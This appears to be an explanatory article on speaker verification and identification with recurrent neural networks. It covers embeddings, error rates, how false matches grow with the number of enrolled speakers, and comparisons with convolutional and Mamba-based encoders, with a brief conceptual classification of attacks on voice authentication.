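# Speaker verification and identification with recurrent neural networks, and their exposure to adversarial audio

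## Verifying a speaker and identifying a speaker

Speaker recognition is the automatic recognition of people from their speech. Phones and smart speakers use it to tell an owner from a visitor, and banks use it to check callers' identities or spot the voices of known fraudsters. Speech recognition, by contrast, works out the words. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the two as near opposites, because a speech recogniser suppresses the differences between voices to recover the text, while a speaker recogniser treats the differences between speech sounds as noise.

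*Speaker verification* decides whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be, while *speaker identification* decides which of several enrolled people is speaking. Both run the same computation on the recording and differ only in how the system uses the resulting scores, but that difference greatly affects accuracy and security.

Heigold, Moreno and colleagues at Google applied a recurrent neural network to verification in *End-to-End Text-Dependent Speaker Verification* (2015), as far as they knew for the first time. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Its two common forms are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Such networks helped make voice matching accurate enough for consumer devices, which also gave people a reason to fool these systems. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication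 and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) dates the first documented attack to the 1990s, when researchers got past an early verifier by playing it a recording. Attackers can now also clone a voice or add an *adversarial perturbation*, a small change to the audio that is computed to alter the model's decision but sounds almost the same to people.

### From sound to a score

When someone says "Ok Google" to a phone, the microphone turns the sound into a list of pressure measurements, typically 16,000 a second. *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's production system, which then processes a segment of about 0.8 seconds containing the phrase.

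1. The system cuts the segment into frames 25 milliseconds long and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap. At 16,000 measurements a second, one frame holds 400 of them. Speech changes little within so short a time, so each frame is roughly a snapshot of one sound.
2. For each frame the system measures the energy in 40 frequency bands and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale: narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing separates pitches. A frame now consists of 40 numbers, and 80 frames make 3,200.
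3. An LSTM reads the 80 frames in order. The system takes the network's output after the last frame, passes it through one more layer and scales the result to length 1. This is the *speaker embedding*, or d-vector: a fixed-length list of numbers, 64 of them in this system and 256 in Google's system for unrestricted speech.
4. The system compares the embedding with one it has stored, which gives a similarity score.
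5. A decision rule turns the score into an answer.

Training arranges the 64 numbers so that recordings of one speaker lie closer together than recordings of different speakers. Only these distances matter, and no single number represents a trait such as pitch or accent.

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a new recording with embedding $e$ and a stored embedding $m$ it is

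$$S = \frac{e \cdot m}{\|e\|\,\|m\|}$$

where the top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Real embeddings are long, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. If the stored embedding is (0.6, 0.8), a new recording at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and one at (1, 0) scores 0.6. Identical directions score 1, and opposite directions score −1.

### Training, enrolment and test

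The stored embedding comes from an earlier stage. Heigold and colleagues divide the life of a verification system into three.

In *training*, engineers adjust the network's weights on recordings from many people. The larger of the paper's two training sets held 22 million utterances from 80,000 speakers. In *enrolment*, a user supplies a few recordings (one to nine in the paper's data), and the system averages their embeddings into a stored *voiceprint*. In *test*, or everyday use, the system scores a new recording against that voiceprint.

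The network's weights stay fixed after training, so it can serve speakers who were not in its training data. Bai and Zhang (2020), in *Speaker Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, note that some research trains and tests on the same set of speakers. This reduces the task to ordinary classification, whereas most real systems must accept new users at any time.

The word "voiceprint" is somewhat misleading because it suggests that each person has a vocal imprint as stable and unique as a fingerprint. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for such an imprint in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* and found no support for it. A person's recorded speech varies with health, mood, age, speaking style and microphone, and different people's ranges overlap. Embeddings also contain information about things other than the speaker. Yang and colleagues cite experiments that recovered information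 about the words, the channel and the length of the recording from x-vectors, a widely used kind of neural embedding. A high score therefore means that two recordings are similar according to one model. How strongly that supports a common speaker depends on how often recordings of different people get the same score.

### Verification and its two errors

A verifier accepts the claimed identity if the score is above a *threshold*. Its two error rates are the *false acceptance rate*, the share of impostor attempts it accepts, and the *false rejection rate*, the share of genuine attempts it rejects.

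Here are invented scores for twenty attempts to pass as a user called Ana.

| Who is speaking | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Ana | 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.48 |
| Ten strangers | 0.70, 0.63, 0.55, 0.49, 0.44, 0.38, 0.31, 0.25, 0.19, 0.08 |

No threshold separates the two rows, because the best stranger outscores three of Ana's own attempts. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

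| Threshold | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.62 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.71 | 30% | 0% |

The two rates are equal at a threshold of 0.62. Their shared value, here 20%, is the *equal error rate* (EER). Researchers like it because it summarizes a system in one number that does not depend on the choice of threshold.

The equal error rate is a poor guide to how a product behaves. Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) write in *VoxWatch* that practical systems seldom run at the equal-error point, because operators set the threshold to suit the business. The paper therefore also reports the false rejection rate at 0.5% false acceptance and the false acceptance rate at 5% false rejection.

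A third measure puts a price on each error. Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026), in *OpenSVBench*, use the detection cost

$$D = 0.05 \times \text{(false rejection rate)} + 0.95 \times \text{(false acceptance rate)}$$

which treats both errors as equally expensive and supposes that 5% of attempts are genuine. They divide it by 0.05, the cost of simply refusing everybody. For Ana's scores the threshold of 0.71 gives 0.3, while the equal-error threshold of 0.62 gives 4.0, four times worse than refusing everybody. The best threshold depends on how common impostors are, and most real services meet far fewer than this formula supposes.

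Error rates also depend on whether the speaker must say a set phrase, as *text-dependent* systems require, or can say anything, as *text-independent* systems allow. With a set phrase, the enrolment and test recordings contain the same sounds in the same order, so most of the remaining difference comes from the voice and the recording conditions. This allowed Google to use a phrase lasting about 0.6 seconds. Free speech of that length gives a system very little information about the voice. Across the 18 public systems that Shangguan and colleagues tested, the average EER on clips from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews, was 31.2% at half a second and 4.7% at three seconds. A wake phrase can also help a shared device tell household members apart, although Chen and colleagues write that text-dependent systems serve only for verification.

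Current systems do extremely well on the standard tests but much worse under some deployment conditions, so an EER is little use for judging a product unless the test conditions are given. Shangguan and colleagues cite an EER of 0.14% on VoxCeleb1-O, the most widely used list of test pairs. On their own benchmark, which covers 11 kinds of deployment condition, including distant microphones, overlapping speakers and years between recordings, the best public system averages 9.96%. Its EER stays at about 26–27% when the genre of the recording changes between enrolment and test.

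### Identification, with and without strangers

In identification, the system scores the new recording against every enrolled voiceprint. For example, if a household has enrolled Ana, Ben and Chloe, a visitor's voice might score 0.41, 0.33 and 0.18 against their voiceprints.

*Closed-set identification* assumes that the speaker must be one of the enrolled people and returns the highest scorer:

$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_k S_k$$

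The system identifies the visitor as Ana despite the low score of 0.41, because its rule has no threshold. A closed-set system always identifies a stranger as one of its enrolled speakers.

*Open-set identification* allows the answer "none of them". The system finds the highest score and checks it against a threshold. At 0.62, it would reject the visitor. Bai and Zhang point out that verification is open-set identification with one person enrolled.

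An open-set system can make three kinds of error: it can reject an enrolled person, accept a stranger, or detect that an enrolled person is speaking but pick the wrong one. *Analysis of multitarget detection for speaker and language recognition* (Singer and Reynolds, 2004) treats the task as a combination of closed-set identification and detection, and relates the third error, confusion, to the other two.

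Closed-set results can look impressive because every test speaker is one of the known candidates. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, who popularised the word "voiceprint", reported 99.65% correct identification by visually comparing spectrograms, which are pictures of sound energy over time and frequency. According to Yang and colleagues, the experiments were closed-set and used isolated words recorded around the same time. Such a result doesn't measure how often the method would mistake someone outside the set for one of its members, which is usually what a court or a bank needs to know.

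### Why more enrolled people make it harder

If the threshold is set so that a single comparison wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, a stranger has a 0.99 probability of not matching a given voiceprint. If 100 people have enrolled and the comparisons are independent, the stranger matches none of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37. The chance of at least one false match is therefore about 63%.

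In general, if one comparison has a false match rate $p$ and there are $N$ voiceprints, the chance is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

All biometrics have this problem. Daugman's *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification* compares the probability of a false acceptance in a one-to-one check with that in an exhaustive database search. The US standards institute NIST gives the formula above and the approximation $Np$ for cases where $p$ is much smaller than $1/N$. The approximation is not valid for a $p$ of 1% and 100 people, where it would give 100%.

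| People enrolled | Strangers who match at least one, at 1% per comparison | Rate per comparison needed to keep the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.050% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.010% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.002% |

As the last column shows, for the system to accept strangers no more often with 100 people enrolled than with one, the false-acceptance rate of each comparison has to be about a hundred times lower. That requires a stricter threshold, which also rejects more of the enrolled people.

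The independence assumption makes the figures somewhat too pessimistic. All 100 comparisons use the same recording, so their results tend to be correlated. A stranger with a common sort of voice may resemble several members, while one with an unusual voice may resemble none. In the extreme case, if 1% of strangers sounded like everyone enrolled and the rest sounded like no one, the total would stay at 1% however many people enrolled. NIST also warns that the formula fails for search algorithms that do something other than $N$ separate comparisons, whose error rates have to be measured.

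Measured error rates on voices are somewhat lower than the formula predicts. *HyVox* (Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 households using a very small network for low-power chips. It is a spiking network, which passes brief pulses between its units, rather than an LSTM or GRU. With two members enrolled, the EER for telling members from guests was 5.5%. With 20 people enrolled and the same threshold, the system admitted 32.1% of guests, compared with about 43% if the errors were independent. Admissions rise with enrollment because the system judges a guest by the best of $n$ scores, and the best of twenty tends to be higher than the best of two.

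Peri and colleagues found the same thing at a larger scale, using *watchlists*, stored sets of voices that a bank or border agency wants to catch. They held the false rejection rate at 5% and found that a mid-sized convolutional network's false acceptance rate rose from 2.4% with 50 people on the list to 16.1% with 500. If false matches were independent across the people on the list, the rate would have risen to about 22%.

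Raising the threshold recovers part of the loss. Addy and colleagues raised theirs from 0.78 for two members to 0.83 for twenty, which brought both error rates to 13.2%. MITRE's *Open-Set Speaker Identification Analysis* (2012), an earlier study of a verification system extended to identification, also concluded that the two tasks need separate thresholds. A better network helps more. Peri and colleagues also tested a larger network, which had a verification EER of 0.41%, compared with 1.02% for the mid-sized one. With a list of 1,210 people and a false rejection rate of 5%, it wrongly accepted only 3.7% of strangers.

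A network's results can differ widely between verification and identification. In *Deep Speaker*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2017) at Baidu scored each of 3,800 test recordings against 100 candidates: one other recording of the same person and 99 recordings of other people. Their recurrent (GRU) network had an equal error rate (EER) of 2.77% in verification. In identification, the right candidate scored highest 89.5% of the time.

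The network's 2.77% equal error rate in verification is compatible with its 10.5% error rate in identification. At the equal-error threshold, between two and three of the 99 wrong candidates score high enough to be accepted on average, but the network still identifies the right person in most trials because the right score is usually higher. The 89.5% identification accuracy is a closed-set figure, meaning every test speaker is enrolled, so it does not measure how often a stranger would be accepted. At the same threshold, a stranger would match at least one of 100 enrolled people about 94% of the time if the matches were independent.

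With good recordings and a strong network, most of the remaining difficulty lies in rejecting strangers rather than telling enrolled people apart. Peri and colleagues report that once their systems correctly decided that a voice belonged to an enrolled speaker, they named the person with over 99% precision. Most of those tests used 30 seconds of enrolment speech and 5 seconds of test speech, whereas Li and colleagues had single recordings of about four seconds. Peri and colleagues' networks were also several years newer.

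### Before neural embeddings

Li and colleagues compared their network with an *i-vector* system, which had an EER of 13.79% and an identification accuracy of 51.72% on the same recordings. I-vectors developed from the Gaussian mixture model, which describes the frames of speech as a blend of many bell-shaped clusters. Engineers fitted one such model, the *universal background model*, to speech from a large population, then shifted it to fit each enrolled speaker. They scored a new recording by how much better the shifted model explained it than the background model did. With 1,024 clusters, as in a baseline that Heigold and colleagues used, the shifted centres amount to tens of thousands of numbers. The i-vector compresses them by assuming that the centre of cluster $c$ moves from $\mu_c$ to $\mu_c + T_c v$, where the matrix $T_c$ comes from training data and $v$, a list of a few hundred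 numbers, summarises the recording. A separate model, probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), then scored two i-vectors by how much more probable the pair was if one person had produced both than if two people had. According to Yang and colleagues, the i-vector represents the speaker and the recording channel together because an earlier method, joint factor analysis, had tried to model them separately, but its channel part still contained information about the speaker. Li and colleagues saw the main weakness of i-vector systems as the training, because engineers trained the stages separately, on different subtasks, and didn't optimise the whole system for the final decision. A neural network can learn all the steps from frames to score together.

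### Three questions about an attacker

Whether an attacker can fool this system depends on what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants and how the audio reaches it.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A *white-box* attacker knows its inner workings, including the weights, and can calculate exactly how each small change to a recording would move the score. A *black-box* attacker sees at most the outputs. Kamel and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only accept or reject, and use "grey-box" for those who also see scores. Chen and colleagues call both black-box, which is the more common-sense usage. The distinction still matters in practice because an attacker who sees scores can tell whether a change brought the recording closer to acceptance, while one who sees only a rejection gets almost no such guidance.

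In a *targeted* attack, the attacker tries to pass as a specific person, such as the owner of a particular bank account. Chen and colleagues call an attack *untargeted* when passing as any enrolled person is enough. Kamel and colleagues also include attempts to make the system reject its genuine users.

Attacks differ in whether the audio arrives by file, by phone line or through the air. An attacker who can submit a file controls every sample in it. A phone line filters and compresses the signal. An attack *over the air* must still work after the sound has passed through a loudspeaker, a room with echoes and background noise, and a microphone that the attacker did not choose. Kamel and colleagues group files and phone calls as "over-the-line".

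Chen and colleagues counted 40 distinct attack scenarios by combining these questions with the recognition task, the speakers' genders and whether scores are visible. A success rate measured in one scenario may not hold in the others.

The task matters because each decision rule sets its own condition for success.

| Task | To pass as one chosen person | To pass as anyone enrolled |
|---|---|---|
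| Verification | That person's score is above the threshold | The same condition |
| Closed-set identification | That person's score is the highest | No condition: every recording gets a name |
| Open-set identification | That person's score is the highest and above the threshold | Any score is above the threshold |

The two goals merge in verification because there is only one person to impersonate. Kamel and colleagues call verification the most security-critical task because a false acceptance directly gives the impostor access to the account or phone. An attacker who only wants to lock out the genuine user must instead lower that user's score.

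Closed-set identification is the weakest of the three against strangers. A stranger who doesn't mind which listed speaker they are taken for only has to speak. To be identified as Ana, they have to score higher for Ana than for Ben or Chloe, but even 0.41 is enough if the other two scores are lower. Whether this is a security problem depends on what the system does with the name. Playing the wrong playlist is only a nuisance, but if the system also accepts purchases, a stranger can steal from Ana by charging them to her.

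Open-set identification brings back the threshold, so an attacker who wants to be identified as Ana must score above it and also match Ana's voice more closely than any other enrolled speaker's. An attacker who will accept any identity gets another chance with each person enrolled. In the households studied by Addy and colleagues, when twenty people had enrolled but the threshold was still the one set for two, the system accepted nearly a third of guests, even though they were not trying to impersonate anyone.

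A caller on a bank's fraud watchlist is already enrolled in the system and aims to avoid a match instead of producing one. The caller does not need to sound like anyone in particular and only has to keep every score below the threshold.

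## Choosing the recurrent network

The network that turns frames of sound into an embedding matters both to a builder who wants accurate scores and to an attacker who wants to change them. For several years after 2015, that network was often an LSTM or a GRU. Most new speaker encoders use convolutions or attention instead, though recurrence has lately come back in altered forms. The choice between these types depends on how long the recordings are, what hardware runs the network, and whether the result must be ready as the person stops talking.

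### What happens at each frame

A recurrent network computes its output for a frame from two things: the frame itself, $x_t$ (40 numbers in Google's systems), and its own output for the frame before, $h_{t-1}$. The simplest version is

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets called biases, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The same weights serve every frame, so a longer recording takes more steps but no more weights. An ordinary feedforward network takes a fixed number of frames all at once, as one long list.

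This simple version is hard to train. To find out how an early frame affected the final score, the training procedure works backwards through the frames and multiplies by another factor at each one. Over 80 frames the product usually shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The LSTM, which dates from 1997, avoids much of the trouble by keeping a separate memory, the cell state $c_t$, and updating it mainly by addition:

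$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ maps numbers to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets the fraction of each number in the old memory that is kept. The list $g_t$ holds possible new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it is added to the memory. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the output. All the gates depend on the current frame, so the network can, for example, store information from a vowel and ignore a burst of background noise.

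Small differences in the forget gate's value greatly affect how much the network retains. If the gate stays at 0.99, content from the first of 80 frames has 45% of its strength at the last one, compared with about 0.02% if the gate stays at 0.9. With the biases at zero, as they often are when training begins, the gate sits near 0.5 and almost nothing remains after ten frames. Engineers therefore often start the forget gate's bias at a positive value, which moves the gate closer to 1.

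The GRU, from 2014, does a similar job with less machinery:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)\\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state. Its update gate $z_t$ replaces both the forget gate and the input gate of the LSTM. If 30% of a value in the new state comes from the new content, the other 70% comes from the old value. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into computing the new content.

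The GRU has three blocks of weights and the LSTM has four, so a GRU layer has a quarter fewer weights than an LSTM layer of the same width. The first recurrent layer in Baidu's Deep Speaker has 1,024 units and takes 2,048 inputs. As a GRU, it needs 3 × 1,024 × (2,048 + 1,024) weights, about 9.4 million. As an LSTM, it would need 12.6 million. Li and colleagues chose the GRU because, in earlier speech-recognition experiments, the two were about equally accurate with the same number of weights, but the GRU trained faster and was less likely to diverge.

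### From many outputs to one embedding

After 80 frames, the network has produced 80 lists of numbers, but the system needs only one. The simplest option, which Heigold and colleagues used in 2015, is to keep the last list, $h_T$, and drop the others. This works when the recording is short, because the network has to keep everything useful in memory until the end.

Averaging the outputs over all frames relies less on memory:

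$$\omega = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Deep Speaker pools this way, and so does *TristouNet* (Bredin, 2016), a network built to compare short stretches of speech from French television. TristouNet is *bidirectional*, meaning one LSTM processes the frames forwards and another processes them backwards. The network averages each LSTM's outputs and joins the two averages. With only 16 units in each direction, it had an EER of 21.4% on half-second clips and 11.4% on five-second ones. On two-second clips, its error was about 30% lower than that of the older statistical methods. A bidirectional network can't finish until the recording has ended, so some products can't use it.

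A plain average gives a frame of silence the same weight as a frame of speech. Google's 0.8-second segments still contained some silence and noise around the words. Chowdhury (2017), in *Attention-Based Models for Text-Dependent Speaker Verification*, worked with Google researchers on weighting the frames by *attention*. The network computes a score for each frame from that frame's output, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

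$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{k}\exp(e_k)}, \qquad \omega = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The list $v$, the table $W$ and the bias $b$ are learned with the rest of the network. On "OK Google" and "Hey Google" recordings from 665 people, the average EER fell from 1.72% with the last output to 1.63% with these weights. Using separate halves of the output for the scores and the embedding lowered it to 1.56%, and keeping only the largest weight in each stretch of ten frames lowered it to 1.48%. Plots of the weights showed four bright bands for "O-kay-Goo-gle" and three for "Hey-Goo-gle", so the network was favouring the spoken parts. The total relative reduction of 14% may be slightly overstated, because Chowdhury chose the ten-frame length by its results in the same evaluations.

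Unrestricted speech is also difficult because a recording may last two seconds or a minute. Wan and colleagues trained their network for this kind of speech on segments of 140 to 180 frames and then used it only on segments of about that length. The system slides a window of 160 frames (1.6 seconds) along the recording in steps of 80 frames, so five seconds of speech give five windows. It computes an embedding for each window, scales each embedding to length 1 and averages them. The network never has to retain information for longer than it did in training, but a window that is mostly noise gets the same weight as any other.

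A natural next step is to apply attention to the windows, and *Deep Segment Attentive Embedding for Duration Robust Speaker Verification* (2018) did roughly that. On a VoxCeleb test, attention over segments reduced the EER of an LSTM trained with the loss function of Wan and colleagues from 6.2% to 5.2%.

### The "Ok Google" experiment

Google's 2015 experiment is the main evidence that recurrence helps with a short fixed phrase. The recordings came from anonymised voice searches. Heigold and colleagues added car and cafeteria noise to the training recordings and simulated various distances from the microphone, but they did not alter the enrolment and test recordings, from about 3,000 speakers, in these ways. Every network received the last 80 frames of the phrase. The feedforward networks processed them all at once, while a single LSTM layer of 504 units processed them one by one.

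| Network | EER |
|---|---|
| Small feedforward network | 2.04% |
| Best feedforward network, with one more hidden layer | 1.87% |
| LSTM, one layer of 504 units | 1.36% |

The LSTM made 27% fewer errors than the best competing system, a solid gain, but much of the improvement over older methods did not come from recurrence. On the smaller training set, an i-vector system with PLDA scoring had an EER of 4.66%, compared with 3.86% for a feedforward network that embedded short windows and averaged the embeddings, and 2.90% for one that processed the whole phrase at once. Both kinds of network in the final comparison processed the whole phrase. Both also received exactly 80 frames, so the experiment doesn't test whether recurrence copes with recordings of any length, which is one of the usual arguments for it.

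The cost of the LSTM is easy to work out. Each of its four blocks connects 504 units to 40 inputs and 504 previous outputs, which gives

$$4 \times 504 \times (40 + 504) = 1{,}096{,}704$$

weights, or about 1.1 million, leaving out the biases. The network uses all of them on every frame, so 80 frames take about 88 million multiplications.

According to the paper, the feedforward network had about as many weights as the LSTM and needed about a tenth of the arithmetic. The paper doesn't show how this figure was calculated, and the saving is smaller than one might expect, because a fully connected network that used each of 1.1 million weights once would need only an eightieth of the LSTM's arithmetic. Either way, the LSTM required a lot of computation for a phone in 2015, and Heigold and colleagues hoped that further tuning would make it practical.

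Google's later production network largely solved this. It has three LSTM layers of 128 units, each followed by a *projection*, a small table of weights that shortens the layer's output from 128 numbers to 64 before it goes back into the gates. By a similar count, the network has about 213,000 weights and needs about 17 million multiplications for the phrase. Wan and colleagues compared it with a single LSTM layer of 512 units, more than five times its size. When both used the earlier loss function, the average EER was 3.55% for the small network and 3.30% for the large one. With a training method that balanced two sources of data, the small network did slightly better, at 2.67% against 2.78%. Most of the weights in the original design were therefore probably unnecessary.

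### Free speech, and a convolutional rival

The early results on unrestricted speech were less encouraging. In *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, Mobiny and Najarian (2018) trained two LSTM layers on one-second clips from VoxCeleb and kept only the last output. The EER was 22.9%, only slightly better than the 23.5% of i-vectors with PLDA. On longer clips, the i-vectors had the lower EER. Mobiny and Najarian did not establish why. One possible reason is fading memory, since a forget gate at 0.99 retains only 5% of the first frame's contribution after 300 frames, or three seconds. But they tried no other way of pooling, so the problem may be the use of only the last output rather than the LSTM itself.

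Deep Speaker is a fairer test of recurrence because its two networks were almost the same size and both pooled by averaging over time. One had a convolutional layer followed by three GRU layers of 1,024 units, with 23 million weights in total. The other was a residual convolutional network with 24 million. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position along the time and frequency axes. A residual network adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, which makes many layers easier to train. Both networks produced an embedding of 512 numbers.

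Li and colleagues first trained both networks on 2.2 million Mandarin voice searches from 46,835 people. The GRU did better after training with a softmax loss, which requires the network to identify the training speaker, but worse after a further stage with a triplet loss, which compares recordings directly.

| Test | GRU | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin searches, softmax training | 5.42% | 6.13% |
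| Mandarin searches, softmax then triplet training | 2.77% | 2.23% |
| The same, with about five times as many training speakers | 2.35% | 1.83% |
| Baidu's wake phrase, after fine-tuning | 2.78% | 2.83% |
| English sentences, after fine-tuning | 2.40% | 2.68% |

The convolutional network still beat the GRU on Mandarin searches with much more training data, so a shortage of data did not explain the gap. The two were nearly tied on the wake phrase, and the GRU was slightly better on English. Either was a defensible choice in 2017. The GRU also trained nearly twice as fast, at 0.44 batches a second against 0.23, but Baidu had already optimised its GRU code for speech recognition and had done no comparable work on the convolutional network.

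Adding the two networks' normalised scores gave an EER of 2.07% on the Mandarin searches, lower than either achieved alone, so the networks evidently made partly different mistakes. Combining them requires running 47 million weights for each recording.

### What replaced recurrent encoders

The field nevertheless moved to convolutions. The *x-vector* of 2018 comes from a time-delay network, in which each layer combines a frame with a few of its neighbours, so stacked layers cover a wide stretch of time. The network then takes the mean and standard deviation over all frames. A computer can process all the frames in a layer at once, whereas an LSTM must finish frame 79 before starting frame 80. This parallelism is a large practical advantage on the graphics processors that most groups use for training.

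ECAPA-TDNN, from 2020, improved this design. It scales each channel according to a summary of the whole recording and uses attention to pool the frames into a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation. Other groups adapted residual networks from image recognition, treating the frames and frequency bands as a picture. *Self-supervised models* such as WavLM first train on large amounts of unlabelled speech, for example by filling in hidden parts, and then on recordings with speaker labels.

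Two recent papers compare many of these on VoxCeleb1-O. *Rethinking Leveraging Pre-Trained Multi-Layer Representations for Speaker Verification* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to build on WavLM. *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) presents a family of compact networks that mix one- and two-dimensional convolutions with some attention. All the speaker training in the table used the VoxCeleb2 corpus.

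| Encoder | Weights | EER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector | 4.6 million | 3.86% | Kim and colleagues |
| ECAPA-TDNN, large version | 14.7 million | 0.87% | Kim and colleagues |
| ResNet293, a residual network | 28.6 million | 0.53% | Yakovlev and Okhotnikov |
| WavLM with attention pooling | 318 million | 0.37% | Kim and colleagues |
| W2V-BERT 2.0, self-supervised | 587 million | 0.38% | Yakovlev and Okhotnikov |
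| ReDimNet2, largest | 12.3 million | 0.29% | Yakovlev and Okhotnikov |
| ReDimNet2, smallest | 1.1 million | 1.04% | Yakovlev and Okhotnikov |

The last row most weakens the case for the LSTM, because it shows that a convolutional network can also be small. The smallest ReDimNet2 has as many weights as Google's 504-unit LSTM layer from 2015. It needs 0.33 billion multiply-and-add operations for two seconds of audio, while the LSTM would need about 0.22 billion.

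Differences of a few tenths of a point in such tables don't prove much about architecture. *Wespeaker* (2022), a toolkit that trains several designs with one recipe, got 1.59% from a plain time-delay network, less than half the error Kim and colleagues measured for the x-vector, a network of the same kind. Repeated training runs of the largest ReDimNet2 averaged 0.32%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points.

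The test conditions matter even more. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested several public models on random four-second windows instead of whole recordings. The public ReDimNet2 model's error rate was 1.60%, compared with a published 0.29%. Three older models did better under the same conditions, with 0.88% for ECAPA-TDNN, 0.81% for a 34-layer residual network and 0.79% for CAM++, another time-delay design. With further training on seven corpora and longer windows, ReDimNet2 reached 0.35%, but they don't know how much of the original gap came from the shorter input. Results on full recordings are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for users who speak for four seconds.

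None of these comparisons includes a recurrent network, and we can't tell from the older figures how well one would do. *VoxCeleb2* (2018) reports an EER of 8.8% for i-vectors and 3.95% for a 50-layer residual network on the original VoxCeleb1 test. The LSTM's 6.2%, from the same year, lies between them. But a gap of that size can come largely from training data. One older convolutional network improved from 7.8% to 5.94% when it was trained on the much larger VoxCeleb2 instead of VoxCeleb1. Since then, most of the work on data and training methods has gone into convolutional and self-supervised encoders. A carefully trained LSTM could quite possibly do far better than 6.2% now, but its error rate would have to fall to about a twentieth of that to match the leaders.

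Current toolkits reflect the change. The main encoders in *Kiwano* (2026) are a 200-layer residual network, ECAPA2 (which combines one- and two-dimensional convolutions) and a variant of the x-vector that estimates how reliable each frame is. *Entropy-aware logistic regression for fusion of large-scale speaker recognition systems* (2026) used that toolkit to train a residual network, ECAPA2 and ReDimNet, its three main architectures.

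### Where recurrence is returning

One way to bring recurrence back is to put recurrent layers inside a convolutional network. In *Effective Modeling of Critical Contextual Information for TDNN-based Speaker Verification*, Weng, Yang and Mao (2025) replaced some of the convolutions in ECAPA-TDNN with bidirectional LSTMs. This added one million weights and lowered the EER on VoxCeleb1-O from 0.87% to 0.67%. The result is less impressive than it looks, because the 0.87% comes from ECAPA-TDNN's original publication, and the *Wespeaker* recipe gets 0.73% from ECAPA-TDNN without LSTMs. The detection cost, which matters more than the EER for security, was also slightly worse on that test, at 0.111 against 0.107.

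*State-space models* change the recurrence itself. Like an LSTM, they carry a state from frame to frame, but the update is linear:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

where $u_t$ is the input, $s_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. With no tanh or gate between one state and the next, a computer can combine many steps in parallel during training. In use the model can still take one frame at a time with a fixed amount of memory. *Mamba*, the best-known version, makes the update depend on the current input, which does some of the work of the LSTM's gates.

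*MASV* (Liu, Wan and colleagues at Meta, 2024) adds Mamba layers to ECAPA-TDNN for streaming on devices such as smart glasses. Sound arrives in short buffers, and a network that read the whole recording in both directions would have to wait for it to end. The MASV network runs in both directions only within each buffer, and another Mamba layer carries information forward from one buffer to the next.

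On a private set of studio recordings, ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 0.956% and the Mamba version 0.795%. An improved ECAPA-TDNN without Mamba, which processes separate frequency bands and gradually merges them, had 0.801%. The last two results amount to a tie, because the paper reports both 0.805% and 0.795% for the smaller Mamba network, a larger difference than the one between the two models. The streaming design may still be worth having at equal accuracy, although these results are for clean studio speech, not the speech smart glasses pick up in a street.

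The *xLSTM*, introduced in 2024, updates the LSTM more directly. In one of its two kinds of cell, the gates no longer depend on the previous output, so training can handle many frames in parallel. Yadav, Theodoridis and Tan (2025) used it in *AxLSTMs* to learn general-purpose representations of audio. The closest detailed comparisons come from speech enhancement, the removal of noise from recordings. *Long-Context Modeling Networks for Monaural Speech Enhancement* (2025) found that xLSTM matched or beat Mamba but was slower to train and run. In *xLSTM-SENet* (2025), blocks of ordinary LSTM layers did as well as xLSTM blocks of a similar size, scoring 3.49 against 3.48 for predicted listening quality. Neither paper tests speaker verification, so the xLSTM is so far only a plausible candidate for that task.

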